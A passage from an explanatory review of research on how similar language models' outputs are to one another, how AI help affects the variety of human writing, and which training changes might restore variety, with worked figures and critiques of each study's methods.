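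Here too, a name can be rare across all stories but common in answers to a bare request for a story. Many requests in the post-training data ask for particular characters, and writers on the Reddit forum respond to specific prompts. A better comparison would be how often Elias appears in answers to bare requests, which Hamilton and Mimno do not report. However, they mention seeing similar behaviour with more complex prompts.

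The combined figures also hide large differences between models. Gemini used "Elias" more than 10,000 times per million words, and Claude only nine times. GPT-5.4-Mini preferred "Mara", and OLMo preferred "Elara". Claude gave 56 per cent of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". A name like "Elara" has very high surprisal under any accurate model of published fiction, but someone who has read a few of OLMo's stories could guess it.

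Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured how often 20 models repeated character names in four languages. When the models named characters without special instructions, two characters picked at random shared a name 7.3 per cent of the time on average, the same rate as choosing evenly from about 14 names. The most common names varied by model and language, and turning on a model's reasoning mode did not change them.

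## Similarity between outputs of the same model and of different models

Premise D, that texts which are each probable will resemble one another, does not hold in general. Here are two small collections:

| Easy to predict, but varied | Hard to predict, but alike |
|---|---|
| Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius. | The lighthouse swallowed its own Tuesday. |
| Paris is the capital of France. | A lighthouse swallowed its own Tuesday. |
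| The heart pumps blood around the body. | The lighthouse had swallowed its Tuesday. |

Requiring texts to be probable limits their variety only loosely. Because probabilities add up to 1, no more than ten texts can each have a probability of a tenth or more. But a 100-token text with an average surprisal of 1 bit per token has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which leaves room for about 10³⁰ texts just as probable. Such a text is very predictable compared with the human texts that Holtzman and colleagues scored with GPT-2, which averaged 3.6 bits per token.

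Similarity within a model compares the answers that one model gives to the same prompt. Similarity between models compares one model's answers with another's. Suppose that two models, A and B, can name only oak or pine when someone asks for a tree:

| Model A | Model B | Two answers from one model match | An answer from A matches one from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% oak | 50% oak | 50% | 50% |
| 90% oak | 90% oak | 82% | 82% |
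| 90% oak | 90% pine | 82% | 18% |

If two models each answer with one tree 90 per cent of the time, each model's answers have an entropy of only 0.47 bits. Their answers resemble each other only if both favour the same tree.

### Three ways to measure similarity

The simplest measure of word overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) includes two haiku about prison by different models. One begins "Cold stone walls confine" and the other "Cold steel walls confine". Without function words such as "the", the poems have 12 and 10 distinct words and share three, so their similarity is 3/19, or about 0.16.

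Embeddings, lists of numbers like those Karouzos and colleagues used to represent meaning, can detect similar ideas in different words. Researchers usually compare two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 for most unrelated texts. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The scale depends on the network, so a similarity of 0.8 in one study may not be comparable to 0.8 in another.

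The effective number of distinct outputs is the exponential of their entropy, which is also how perplexity is calculated. The four coffee jokes in the earlier example had an entropy of 1.85 bits before preference training, so their effective number was 2^1.85, or 3.6. This measure is easy to interpret, but researchers must first decide which outputs count as the same.

### The Artificial Hivemind

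The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9.

In 79 per cent of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a line of phone cases, and two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river and a smaller group to a weaver.

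In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2 per cent of 2,150 answers from the original study and in 80.5 per cent of 750 new answers from 15 commercial models. Weaving appeared in 3.3 and 13.6 per cent respectively. Some of the new answers offered a choice of metaphors, but among those that gave just one, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, which made it an unusually favourable example for showing similarity.

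Their main objection concerns the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a subject, and usually a length and format, even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs, for example a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, had a median similarity of about 0.7, and that between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, so some convergence remains after the correction.

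Neither study compared the models with people, who have likened time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Comparisons with people

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used answers that volunteers had written for OpenAssistant, an open collection of chat messages. They compared these with answers from 23 open models to the same 390 prompts in 13 languages:

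| Two answers to the same prompt | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From different models | 0.750 |
| From different people | 0.657 |

Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque. Length could have affected the result, because the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers'. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap between one model's answers and people's. The comparison between different models used only one embedding network.

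In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers, which could be compared by counting exact matches instead of using embeddings. Each model received 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the trees, and "serendipity" made up 46 per cent of answers when the prompt was to pick a word. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total.

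Parikh compared the models with American students in 20 categories, using examples the students had listed for a psychology study around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers, while the most common first answer made up 36 per cent of the students'. For trees, only 31 per cent of students listed "oak" first. Across the 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models, counting one vote per model, and 8.9 for people. The students were making long lists, so the tasks differed. But the students were also a narrow group, and a broader sample of people would probably have varied more.

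The models were not just choosing common words. The winning answer was the most frequent word among the candidates in only 14 of the 96 categories. If the models had chosen among the candidates in proportion to their frequency in general text, the winner's average share would have been 12 per cent instead of 63. The preferences could still come from the training data, since "oak" may be much more common in lists of trees than its overall frequency suggests.

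A model can also give the same answer every time and still differ from other models. Claude Fable 5 named gouda all eight times it was asked for a cheese, while the usual answer across models was cheddar.

### A million poems

Matthews and Hamilton generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. A larger group of models wrote the prompts, so that the results would not depend on one wording. When one model wrote several poems in the same form on the same subject, their average word overlap ranged from 0.08 for couplets to 0.16 for haiku. By this measure, the two prison haiku by different models are about as alike as two haiku by the same model.

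The word "light" appeared in more than 40 per cent of every model's poems, and in 65 per cent of those by the smallest Ministral model. Other words and phrases were common in only one family of models. "Plea" appeared in 26 to 53 per cent of poems by the Gemma models but in no more than 2 per cent of any other model's. Ministral models opened 16.8 per cent of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Among poems in the same form and on the same subject, those by any one model shared more words on average than those by randomly chosen models.

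To measure how heavily each model relied on its favourite words, Matthews and Hamilton ranked content words by the number of poems that contained them. They then calculated how much of the total the top 1 per cent of words accounted for, and did the same for rhyming pairs:

| | Models | Published human poems |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of content words | 46–62% | 25% |
| Top 1% of rhyming pairs | 31–50% | 12% |

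The human baseline has several weaknesses, most of which Matthews and Hamilton acknowledge. It contains only 1,442 poems, compared with about 70,000 per model, and has a different balance of forms and subjects. The poems are also published work, so they probably show more skill and variety than most people's verse. Sample size could account for some of the gap, because a larger collection contains more distinct words and so has more words in its top 1 per cent. If each word's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, increasing the number of distinct words from 10,000 to 50,000 raises the top 1 per cent's share of all the words used from 53 to 60 per cent. A fairer test would use 1,442 poems from each model on matching subjects.

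The models also had a long tail of rare words and rhymes. Every model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, and the most varied one rhymed 6,929, counting only rhymes within two lines of each other. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models can write varied verse but rarely do, and call this laziness. Some of the rare words are errors, such as "eting", a fragment of "fle-eting". The rest are of little use to someone who asks for a single poem, because each one seldom appears.

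### Similar content in different words

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, tested whether embedding similarity matches how similar readers find two answers. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form, with three ratings per pair. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings for meaning, while matching the answers sentence by sentence gave 0.61. With only 90 pairs, the size of that difference is uncertain. For form, which includes length, layout and lists, the correlation was 0.14 and not statistically significant. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but raters gave it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity and 1 for form.

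The researchers then compared 18 models' answers to 279 open-ended requests, using 25 measures. To put the measures on one scale, they calculated

N = (random − between) / (random − within)

Here "within" and "between" are the average distances between answers to the same request, from one model or from two. "Random" is the distance between answers drawn from all requests and models. N is 1 if another model's answers are as close as the model's own, and 0 if they are no closer than random ones. These are five of the results:

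| Measure | Within | Between | Random | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence meaning | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Words shared in the same order (ROUGE-L) | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| Exact phrases shared (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Stock openings | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words", and that embeddings alone make them look more alike than they are. The score of 0.905 also depends on a lenient baseline, because random pairs usually answer different requests and have little in common. Even by embedding distance, answers from two different models were 74 per cent further apart than answers from the same model.

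### Are models becoming more alike?

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) found that the outputs of different providers' models are becoming more similar. The study compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, pairing models from different providers that came out at about the same time. When the task was to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, the average embedding distance between models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 over that period. On the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The distance also fell in all 1,000 reruns with different selections of models.

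Qiu and colleagues reached a different conclusion from 15 open models, one from each of five families for each year from 2024 to 2026. Distances within a model changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of them. Distances between models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14. The models had become more like themselves but, on most measures, less like one another:

| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024–2026 |
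|---|---|
| Embedding | −10.0% |
| Sentence-by-sentence meaning | +9.6% |
| Words shared in the same order (ROUGE-L) | +3.2% |
| Exact phrases shared (BLEU) | +1.2% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Richness of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Stock closings | +169.0% |

The two studies agree on embedding distance, the only measure both used. Their conclusions conflict because Patel and colleagues treat a fall in this distance as convergence, while Qiu and colleagues found that answers were becoming less similar in their specific content and wording. Models may increasingly cover the same themes while making different points about them.

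Embedding distance between models can also fall without the models moving closer together. Scale every embedding to length 1, and let a and b be the average embeddings of two models' answers to one prompt. The average cosine distance between the models is then exactly

between = ½ (within A + within B) + ½ |a − b|²

Qiu and colleagues report a distance of 0.176 between models, of which 0.101 comes from variation within each model and 0.075 from differences between the models' average answers. If each model becomes more repetitive, the variation within models shrinks and the total distance falls, even if the average answers stay equally far apart. Patel and colleagues took only one answer per model for each prompt, so they could not separate the two parts. Some or all of the decline they found could be due to each model repeating itself more.

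The two studies also sampled different models. Patel and colleagues included many commercial models, whereas Qiu and colleagues found their trend in five families of fairly small open models. In Parikh's study of one-word answers, newer models from the major developers gave more conventional answers overall, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when Parikh compared small models with small ones and flagships with flagships. Answers from GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, while those from several recent Claude models became less so.

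### Shared data and shared preferences

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) lists Common Crawl, Wikipedia and books among the sources that early GPT, Llama and PaLM models shared. Next-token loss rewards every model for matching its data, so two perfect models of the same data would be identical. Two answers from different models would then be as similar as two answers from the same model, but the answers would also be as varied as the writing the models learned from. Shared pre-training data can therefore explain why models are alike, but not why their answers vary so little.

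Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that pre-training accounts for the narrowness too. When they gave the Llama 3.1 base model the start of a sentence about time, it produced varied metaphors, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", like an assistant's reply, 87 per cent of its metaphors compared time to a river. Base models from the OLMo and Qwen families favoured a thief, in 85 and 76 per cent of their metaphors. All three most often described doubt as a shadow and language as a bridge. Starting the prompt with three well-known metaphors instead of the greeting also made the Llama model produce more rivers and thieves.

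Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama model on about 1,000 examples. Adding one example of a metaphor the model already tended to produce made that metaphor much more common, but adding one example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect. They conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies convergence but does not introduce it, and suggest that convergence may follow from the training objective. Their results limit both claims. Five to seven copies of the sandwich example were enough for the model to learn that comparison, and the same base model, trained with the same objective, wrote varied metaphors when the prompt contained neither the greeting nor the well-known metaphors. The tests covered metaphors on only five topics.

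Training on synthetic data can also make models more similar. Olmo 3, for instance, was fine-tuned on examples generated by QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, and may have picked up those models' habits. Training data collected from the web can also include other models' output. Vu and colleagues found that training on such output can teach a model concepts missing from its own data, but can also make models more alike on shared tasks. Jiang and colleagues name synthetic data as a possible cause of the similarity they measured, but commercial developers disclose too little for anyone to check.

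Shared preferences can make models either more or less alike, depending on where they start. Suppose that two models know the same four coffee jokes. Model A tells them 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the time, and model B is the same except that it prefers the second joke to the first. Both then go through preference training with the strongest typicality bias from the earlier example (α = 5β):

| | Before | After |
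|---|---|---|
| Two requests to one model get the same joke | 30% | 72% |
| A request to each model gets the same joke | 29% | 25% |

The raters' bias is the same for both models, but it amplifies a small initial difference between them. If both models had started with the same most likely output, the chance of their outputs matching would also have risen to 72 per cent.

Reward models may also make outputs more alike. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of several hundred answers and found that people often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Automatic scores matched average human ratings less closely when answers were of similar quality. A reward model that scores one answer above others that are equally good can push a language model towards that answer, and developers who use similar reward models may push their language models towards the same one.

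Later training can make models answer quite differently even when they share pre-training. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but their most common answers differed in 40 of Parikh's 96 categories. Measured against the pooled answers of all other models, V3-0324's answers had an average surprisal of 1.61 bits and V3.2's had 3.23, the third highest of the 105 models. Much of that gap came from wider sampling, and it narrowed to about half a bit under greedy decoding.

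## Variety in human writing done with AI help

People who write with a model can reject its suggestions, rewrite them or use only a few, so their writing need not be as narrow in range as the model's own output. Researchers have studied whether it is with experiments that compare people writing with and without a model, and with observational studies that look for changes in published writing after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The experiments are better evidence about causes, but they mostly involve short pieces by recruited participants.

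### Stories built on a model's ideas

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly gave some writers no AI, some the option of one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and some the option of up to five. Another 600 people each rated six stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. These are the differences from the stories written without it:

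| | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's average story | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

Usefulness here means that a story suited its audience and might become a publishable book. The similarity score is 100 times the cosine similarity between a story's embedding and the average embedding of the other stories in its group. Scores for the unassisted stories spanned 8.1 points, so AI ideas changed the average score by about a tenth of that range.

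Ratings improved mainly for less creative writers, as measured by a test in which people list ten words as different from one another as possible. High scorers gained little. When low scorers could use up to five AI ideas, raters judged their stories up to 26.6 per cent better written, which put them level with high scorers.

Writers wrote the final stories themselves but stayed close to the AI ideas they had seen. Their stories were about 5 per cent more similar to those ideas than unassisted stories were to a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma because each writer does better by using the model, but the group produces a narrower range of stories. This is an early result from one model and very short fiction.

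### Co-writing with a base model and a tuned model

Another early experiment also tested whether the kind of model matters. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 people with writing or copyediting experience to write essays of about 300 words on ten topics. In each session, a participant wrote one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. When writing with a model, participants pressed the tab key to see five possible continuations. They had to do this at least five times per essay, but they could reject every suggestion.

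They accepted about 70 per cent of requests' suggestions from either model, and each model supplied roughly a third of the characters in the finished essays. Padmakumar and He collected 100 essays in each setting and used another model to list each essay's main points:

| | Alone | With base model | With tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of main points (ROUGE-L) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
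| Distinct main points, as a share of all | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word phrases, as a share of all | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

The tuned model made the essays significantly more alike, while the base model had no statistically significant effect. Similarity rose about a third as much with the base model as with the tuned one, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a weak effect. The tuned model was also more than two years newer, so feedback may not be the only relevant difference.

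Keystroke records showed that the repetition came from the tuned model's contributions. The phrases participants typed themselves were as varied with a model as without one. The tuned model's five suggestions for a single request also overlapped nearly twice as much as the base model's. Both models ran at a temperature of 0.9, so the sampling settings cannot explain the gap. A model trained only on next-token prediction could therefore write a third of the text in people's essays without clearly reducing their variety, which fits the evidence that post-training causes most of the reduction.

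### Combining the experiments

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combines 61 measurements from 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI and people working alone. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as d = 0.334, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call an effect of this size small. If similarity scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen AI-assisted piece would score higher for similarity than a randomly chosen unassisted one about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI made no difference.

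The loss of variety was greatest for tasks that ask for ideas within constraints, such as ways to improve public transport, and smaller for open exercises, such as thinking of uses for a paperclip. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) suggests that people rely more on a model's ideas when a problem calls for specific solutions.

De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's work stayed more alike after they stopped using AI, though only a few studies in the meta-analysis tested for lasting effects. Padmakumar and He had found no such influence on the text people typed themselves, but they studied single sessions. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) adds that existing experiments cover only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users, so the meta-analysis's average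 may not apply to other ways of working.

### Polishing a finished text

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of asking a model to polish a draft, which might seem safer than asking it for ideas. The test was part of a project covering more than 880,000 texts, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. The team included Ziabari and Dehghani, who wrote the opinion article on homogenisation with Sourati.

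The researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer-science abstracts from before ChatGPT and had three models rephrase them or correct their grammar and syntax. They gave each text a score for writing complexity, based on several linguistic features, and measured how widely the scores varied. These are the changes in variance:

| Model | Request | Abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
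| Gemini Pro | Rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro | Correct | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | Rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Correct | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, 70B | Rephrase | −29% | −50% |
| Llama 3, 70B | Correct | +23% | −24% |

Sourati and colleagues summarise the reductions in variety as 21 to 50 per cent, but not every combination fits that range. Gemini's rephrased stories showed no significant change, and Llama's corrections made the abstracts more varied. That increase was statistically significant on one of the two checks and narrowly missed significance on the other.

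Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a 50 per cent fall in variance reduces the standard deviation by about 29 per cent, and a 21 per cent fall reduces it by about 11 per cent. Complexity is only one property of a text, so two equally complex stories can differ in everything else.

Like the opinion article, the paper attributes the loss of variety partly to next-token prediction. The rewriting experiment cannot show this, because all three models had also gone through post-training. Padmakumar and He's experiment, which included a base model, points to post-training instead.

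Polishing also made it harder to tell what kind of person had written a text. Programs that predicted writers' age group, politics, personality and other traits became about six percentage points less accurate on a standard measure. But these programs were trained on the original texts, so some of the drop may come from unfamiliar wording, and programs trained on rewritten texts might do better. Some of the correlations between language and personality that lost statistical significance were also tiny to begin with. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use, for example, fell only from 0.064 to 0.055.

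### Changes in meaning

Sourati and colleagues conclude that polishing preserves meaning, because 87 per cent of rewritten texts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original. Abdulhai, White and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They took 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, each with expert feedback and the student's own revision, and asked GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to revise the first drafts.

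One student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for the cars. Asked only to fix the grammar, Claude wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, yet still concluded that America was not ready. This reverses the student's reasoning but keeps most of the vocabulary, so the two versions could easily have similar embeddings. High embedding similarity shows that the topic is unchanged, but doesn't guarantee that the text still makes the same claim.

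The students' revisions shifted their essays' embeddings slightly, in many directions. The models' revisions caused larger shifts in a common direction, towards an area where no student's essay had been, even when the models were asked for minimal edits or grammar corrections. The plots may exaggerate this contrast because they show only the two dimensions in which the embeddings vary most. Those dimensions capture changes shared by many essays, but may leave out most of the students' varied changes. However, the models also changed the drafts' word frequencies much more than the students did.

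The same paper reports an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. They classed 28 as light users, who had the model write less than 40 per cent of their text, if any, and the rest as heavy users. Heavy users were 68.9 per cent more likely than the control group to take a neutral position, according to an automatic judge. They also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than the control group did, but were about as satisfied with them. Light users' essays and self-ratings resembled those of the control group.

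Access to the model was random, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a firm opinion may have been more likely to let the model write, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people with access to the control group would avoid this problem. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group did, the increase across everyone with access would be about 34 per cent. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few participants.

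Abdulhai and colleagues also examined reviews for a major machine-learning conference in 2026. They chose about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one that a detector classed as machine-written. The machine-written reviews gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers as the cause, but reviewers who use a model may already be more lenient or less careful.

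### Trends since ChatGPT

In the observational part of their project, Sourati and colleagues tracked the monthly variance of writing complexity from 2018 onwards. They used 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles from the site Patch and 80,238 computer-science abstracts. They also estimated the share of machine-written texts with Binoculars, the detector that compares two models' probabilities:

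| | Before ChatGPT | At its release | Afterwards | Did AI use help predict variance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | Falling | No clear change | Fell faster | Yes |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | No clear change | Fell | Yes |
| Local news | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Fell | No |

Variance fell in all three collections after the release. For abstracts, the decline became almost three times as steep as before.

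In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) looked for a similar change in news vocabulary. Juzek had GPT-4.1-mini complete up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021 in each language, then identified the 20 content words that the model most overused compared with the original endings. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. Their frequency rose by an average of 15.1 per cent, while that of comparison words, which the model used about as often as people did, fell by 4.5 per cent. The frequency of the overused words rose by 25.5 per cent in English and 70.8 per cent in German, but fell by 33.2 per cent in Persian and 29.9 per cent in Japanese.

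More frequent use of 20 words does not show that whole articles have become more alike. Using the top 50 words instead of the top 20 reduced the average rise to 9.9 per cent. Juzek cautions that the results do not imply that languages are becoming more similar overall. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), which measured variety in grammar and vocabulary, found that English news remained stable on every measure.

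College admissions essays may also have changed. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants to US universities from before and after the arrival of language models. They proposed that models make the wording of essays more varied but their ideas more alike. In a separate review of tens of thousands of essays at one selective college, the language became more uniform after 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Low-income students more likely to submit AI admissions essays* (2026).

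### Other explanations for the trends

US college admissions rules also changed around the time ChatGPT came out. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions but allowed universities to consider what applicants wrote about how race had affected their lives. Many colleges then revised their essay questions, which could change applicants' topics whether or not they used AI.

Juzek's baseline years fell during the COVID pandemic, when news coverage was unusual, so some words may simply have returned to their normal frequency. This explanation is less likely for the ten languages with data going back to 2012, where words for care, emphasis and importance rose after 2022 well above their average for the previous decade. Some had already been rising slowly, which suggests that AI may have amplified an existing trend. The mix of news outlets also changed from year to year, and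 Juzek could not control for this with the available data. The change was statistically significant in all 34 languages, including the eight where the words became rarer, but with samples this large, even an ordinary shift in the mix of articles can produce a significant result.

The timing of the changes fits AI use better in some collections than in others. The variance of local news dropped at ChatGPT's release, when few reporters could have been using it regularly. A change in the site's contributors or formatting seems at least as likely a cause as AI use. The timing fits better for abstracts because the decline in their variance steepened gradually, though it had begun before the release and the field was changing quickly in other ways.

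To link the trends more directly to AI, Sourati and colleagues used a Granger test, which checks whether one series helps forecast another beyond what the second series' own past can predict. A positive result can still arise if a third factor affects both. The Reddit result is also fragile because the test used data from the previous 20 months, so it had to estimate about 40 coefficients from only 63 usable months.

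The detector, Binoculars, also complicates the findings because it tends to flag unusually predictable text. If people began to write more conventionally without using a model, the detected share of AI text could rise while the variance of complexity fell. Sourati and colleagues report low error rates on standard tests but acknowledge that nobody has systematically evaluated the detector on texts written partly by people and partly by models. The vocabulary studies avoid this problem because they do not need to classify individual texts.

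Even with a perfect detector, the variance of a collection would be a poor guide to how much AI narrows people's writing. Suppose a share s of the texts are AI-polished. If the unpolished texts have variance V, the polished ones have variance W, and their averages differ by m, the variance of the whole collection is

(1 − s)V + sW + s(1 − s)m²

The last term arises because mixing two different styles adds variety. Here is the result if polishing halves the variance from 1 to 0.5:

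| Share of texts polished | Polishing leaves the average unchanged | Polishing shifts the average by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A quarter | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| Half | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last column, the collection is as varied when half the writers use AI as when none do, even though AI halves the variety of the texts it polishes. Stable variety over time, as in English news, therefore does not rule out homogenisation among people who use AI. A fall in variety would not establish it either, because some of the texts may be entirely machine-written.

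### One style or many

Language models could also make writing more varied if people used models with different styles. Trott's *Language models and language change* sets out two competing hypotheses. The homogenisation hypothesis is that widespread use of models fixes existing habits in place and makes people's language more alike. The "nova" hypothesis predicts an explosion of tiny languages, each suited to a particular user or model. People might eventually rely on models to translate between these languages.

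Trott thinks most of the evidence so far supports homogenisation, but warns that our intuitions may mislead us. We expect one person's texts to vary less than those of a million people, and we may expect the same of one model's texts. But a model has learned from far more writers than any person has read, and users can prompt it in many ways.

The three experiments described above could not have revealed a nova effect. Doshi and Hauser's writers all drew ideas from GPT-4, Padmakumar and He's groups each shared a single model, and everyone who had AI help in Abdulhai and colleagues' essay experiment used GPT-4o-mini. If each person had a model adapted to their own style, one person's texts might become more alike but stay different from everyone else's.

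People who use different models may pick up partly different vocabularies, because the models don't all overuse the same words. In a comparison of the English words that models overuse, Juzek found a rank correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku, but only 0.46 between GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini. For brainstorming, *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that giving models different personas can make people's ideas less similar.

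Other findings suggest that models' shared habits are hard to remove. Juzek found that GPT-4.1-mini overused verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" in 24 of the 34 languages. In the self-driving car essays, models from three companies moved students' drafts in the same direction. Asking for a particular style may not remove these habits, since the tuned model in *Narrative Flattening* kept nearly the same style despite such requests.

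The variety of writing done with AI help depends largely on how many people customise their models and how well the customisation works. Researchers could test how well it works by giving each writer a model trained on that person's earlier work, then comparing the group's essays with essays written without a model and essays written with a shared one. To find out whether language is changing, they would also need to follow what people write and say without a model's help. Trott cites a study of podcasts and academic talks on YouTube that found trends similar to those in scientific abstracts, which suggests that some of the models' vocabulary is spreading into speech.

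## What restores variety or surprise

If one stage of the process makes models' prose uniform, changing that stage alone should make the prose more varied. Researchers have tried this at several stages, from the training objective to the wording of the prompt. Their results are hard to compare because the studies measure different things. An intervention can make a model's texts less alike, make each text more surprising, or improve its quality as readers judge it, and it can do one of these without doing the others.

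### Jokes that start from the punchline

The most direct test of next-token prediction is to train models with a different objective. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, did this with artificial tasks that, like creative work, require planning. Their example is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever invents it has to think of "sneakers" first and then work back to shoes and spies, although "sneakers" comes last in the joke.

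In the artificial version, each of several "parent" symbols has its own set of "children". The model trains on triplets made of two children followed by their parent, and has to produce new triplets that obey the same rule. In another task, it writes a jumbled list of links that must form a circle, which loosely represents a plot that has to resolve. The score is the share of outputs that obey the rule, do not appear in the training data and do not repeat one another.

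Next-token loss is still lowest when the model matches the data, so the argument is about how many examples the model needs. When it learns to predict the parent, it already has both children as input and only has to look up the parent they share. Once it has found this shortcut, nothing in training teaches it to choose a parent in advance, so it has to learn which second child can follow which first child. With 10 parents and 100 children each, a model that planned ahead would have to learn 1,000 links between parents and children, while one that goes from child to child has to learn 99,000 ordered pairs.

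Nagarajan and colleagues compared next-token training with teacherless training, which hides the earlier tokens of the answer so that the model must predict all of them from the prompt alone. When they fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on a combination of the teacherless and ordinary next-token losses, its score rose on all four of their tasks, and nearly fivefold on the two that involve a hidden network of relationships. They also tested a small diffusion model, which starts with every token masked and fills in the text over several rounds instead of from left to right. It scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of about the same size.

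The next-token objective did reduce variety in these tasks. The next-token models mostly failed by repeating training examples, because they had not learned the rule well enough to make new ones. Nagarajan and colleagues call this inefficient learning and expect the problem to shrink as the training data grows. This explanation differs from premise A, the claim that next-token loss teaches a model to favour the most common continuation.

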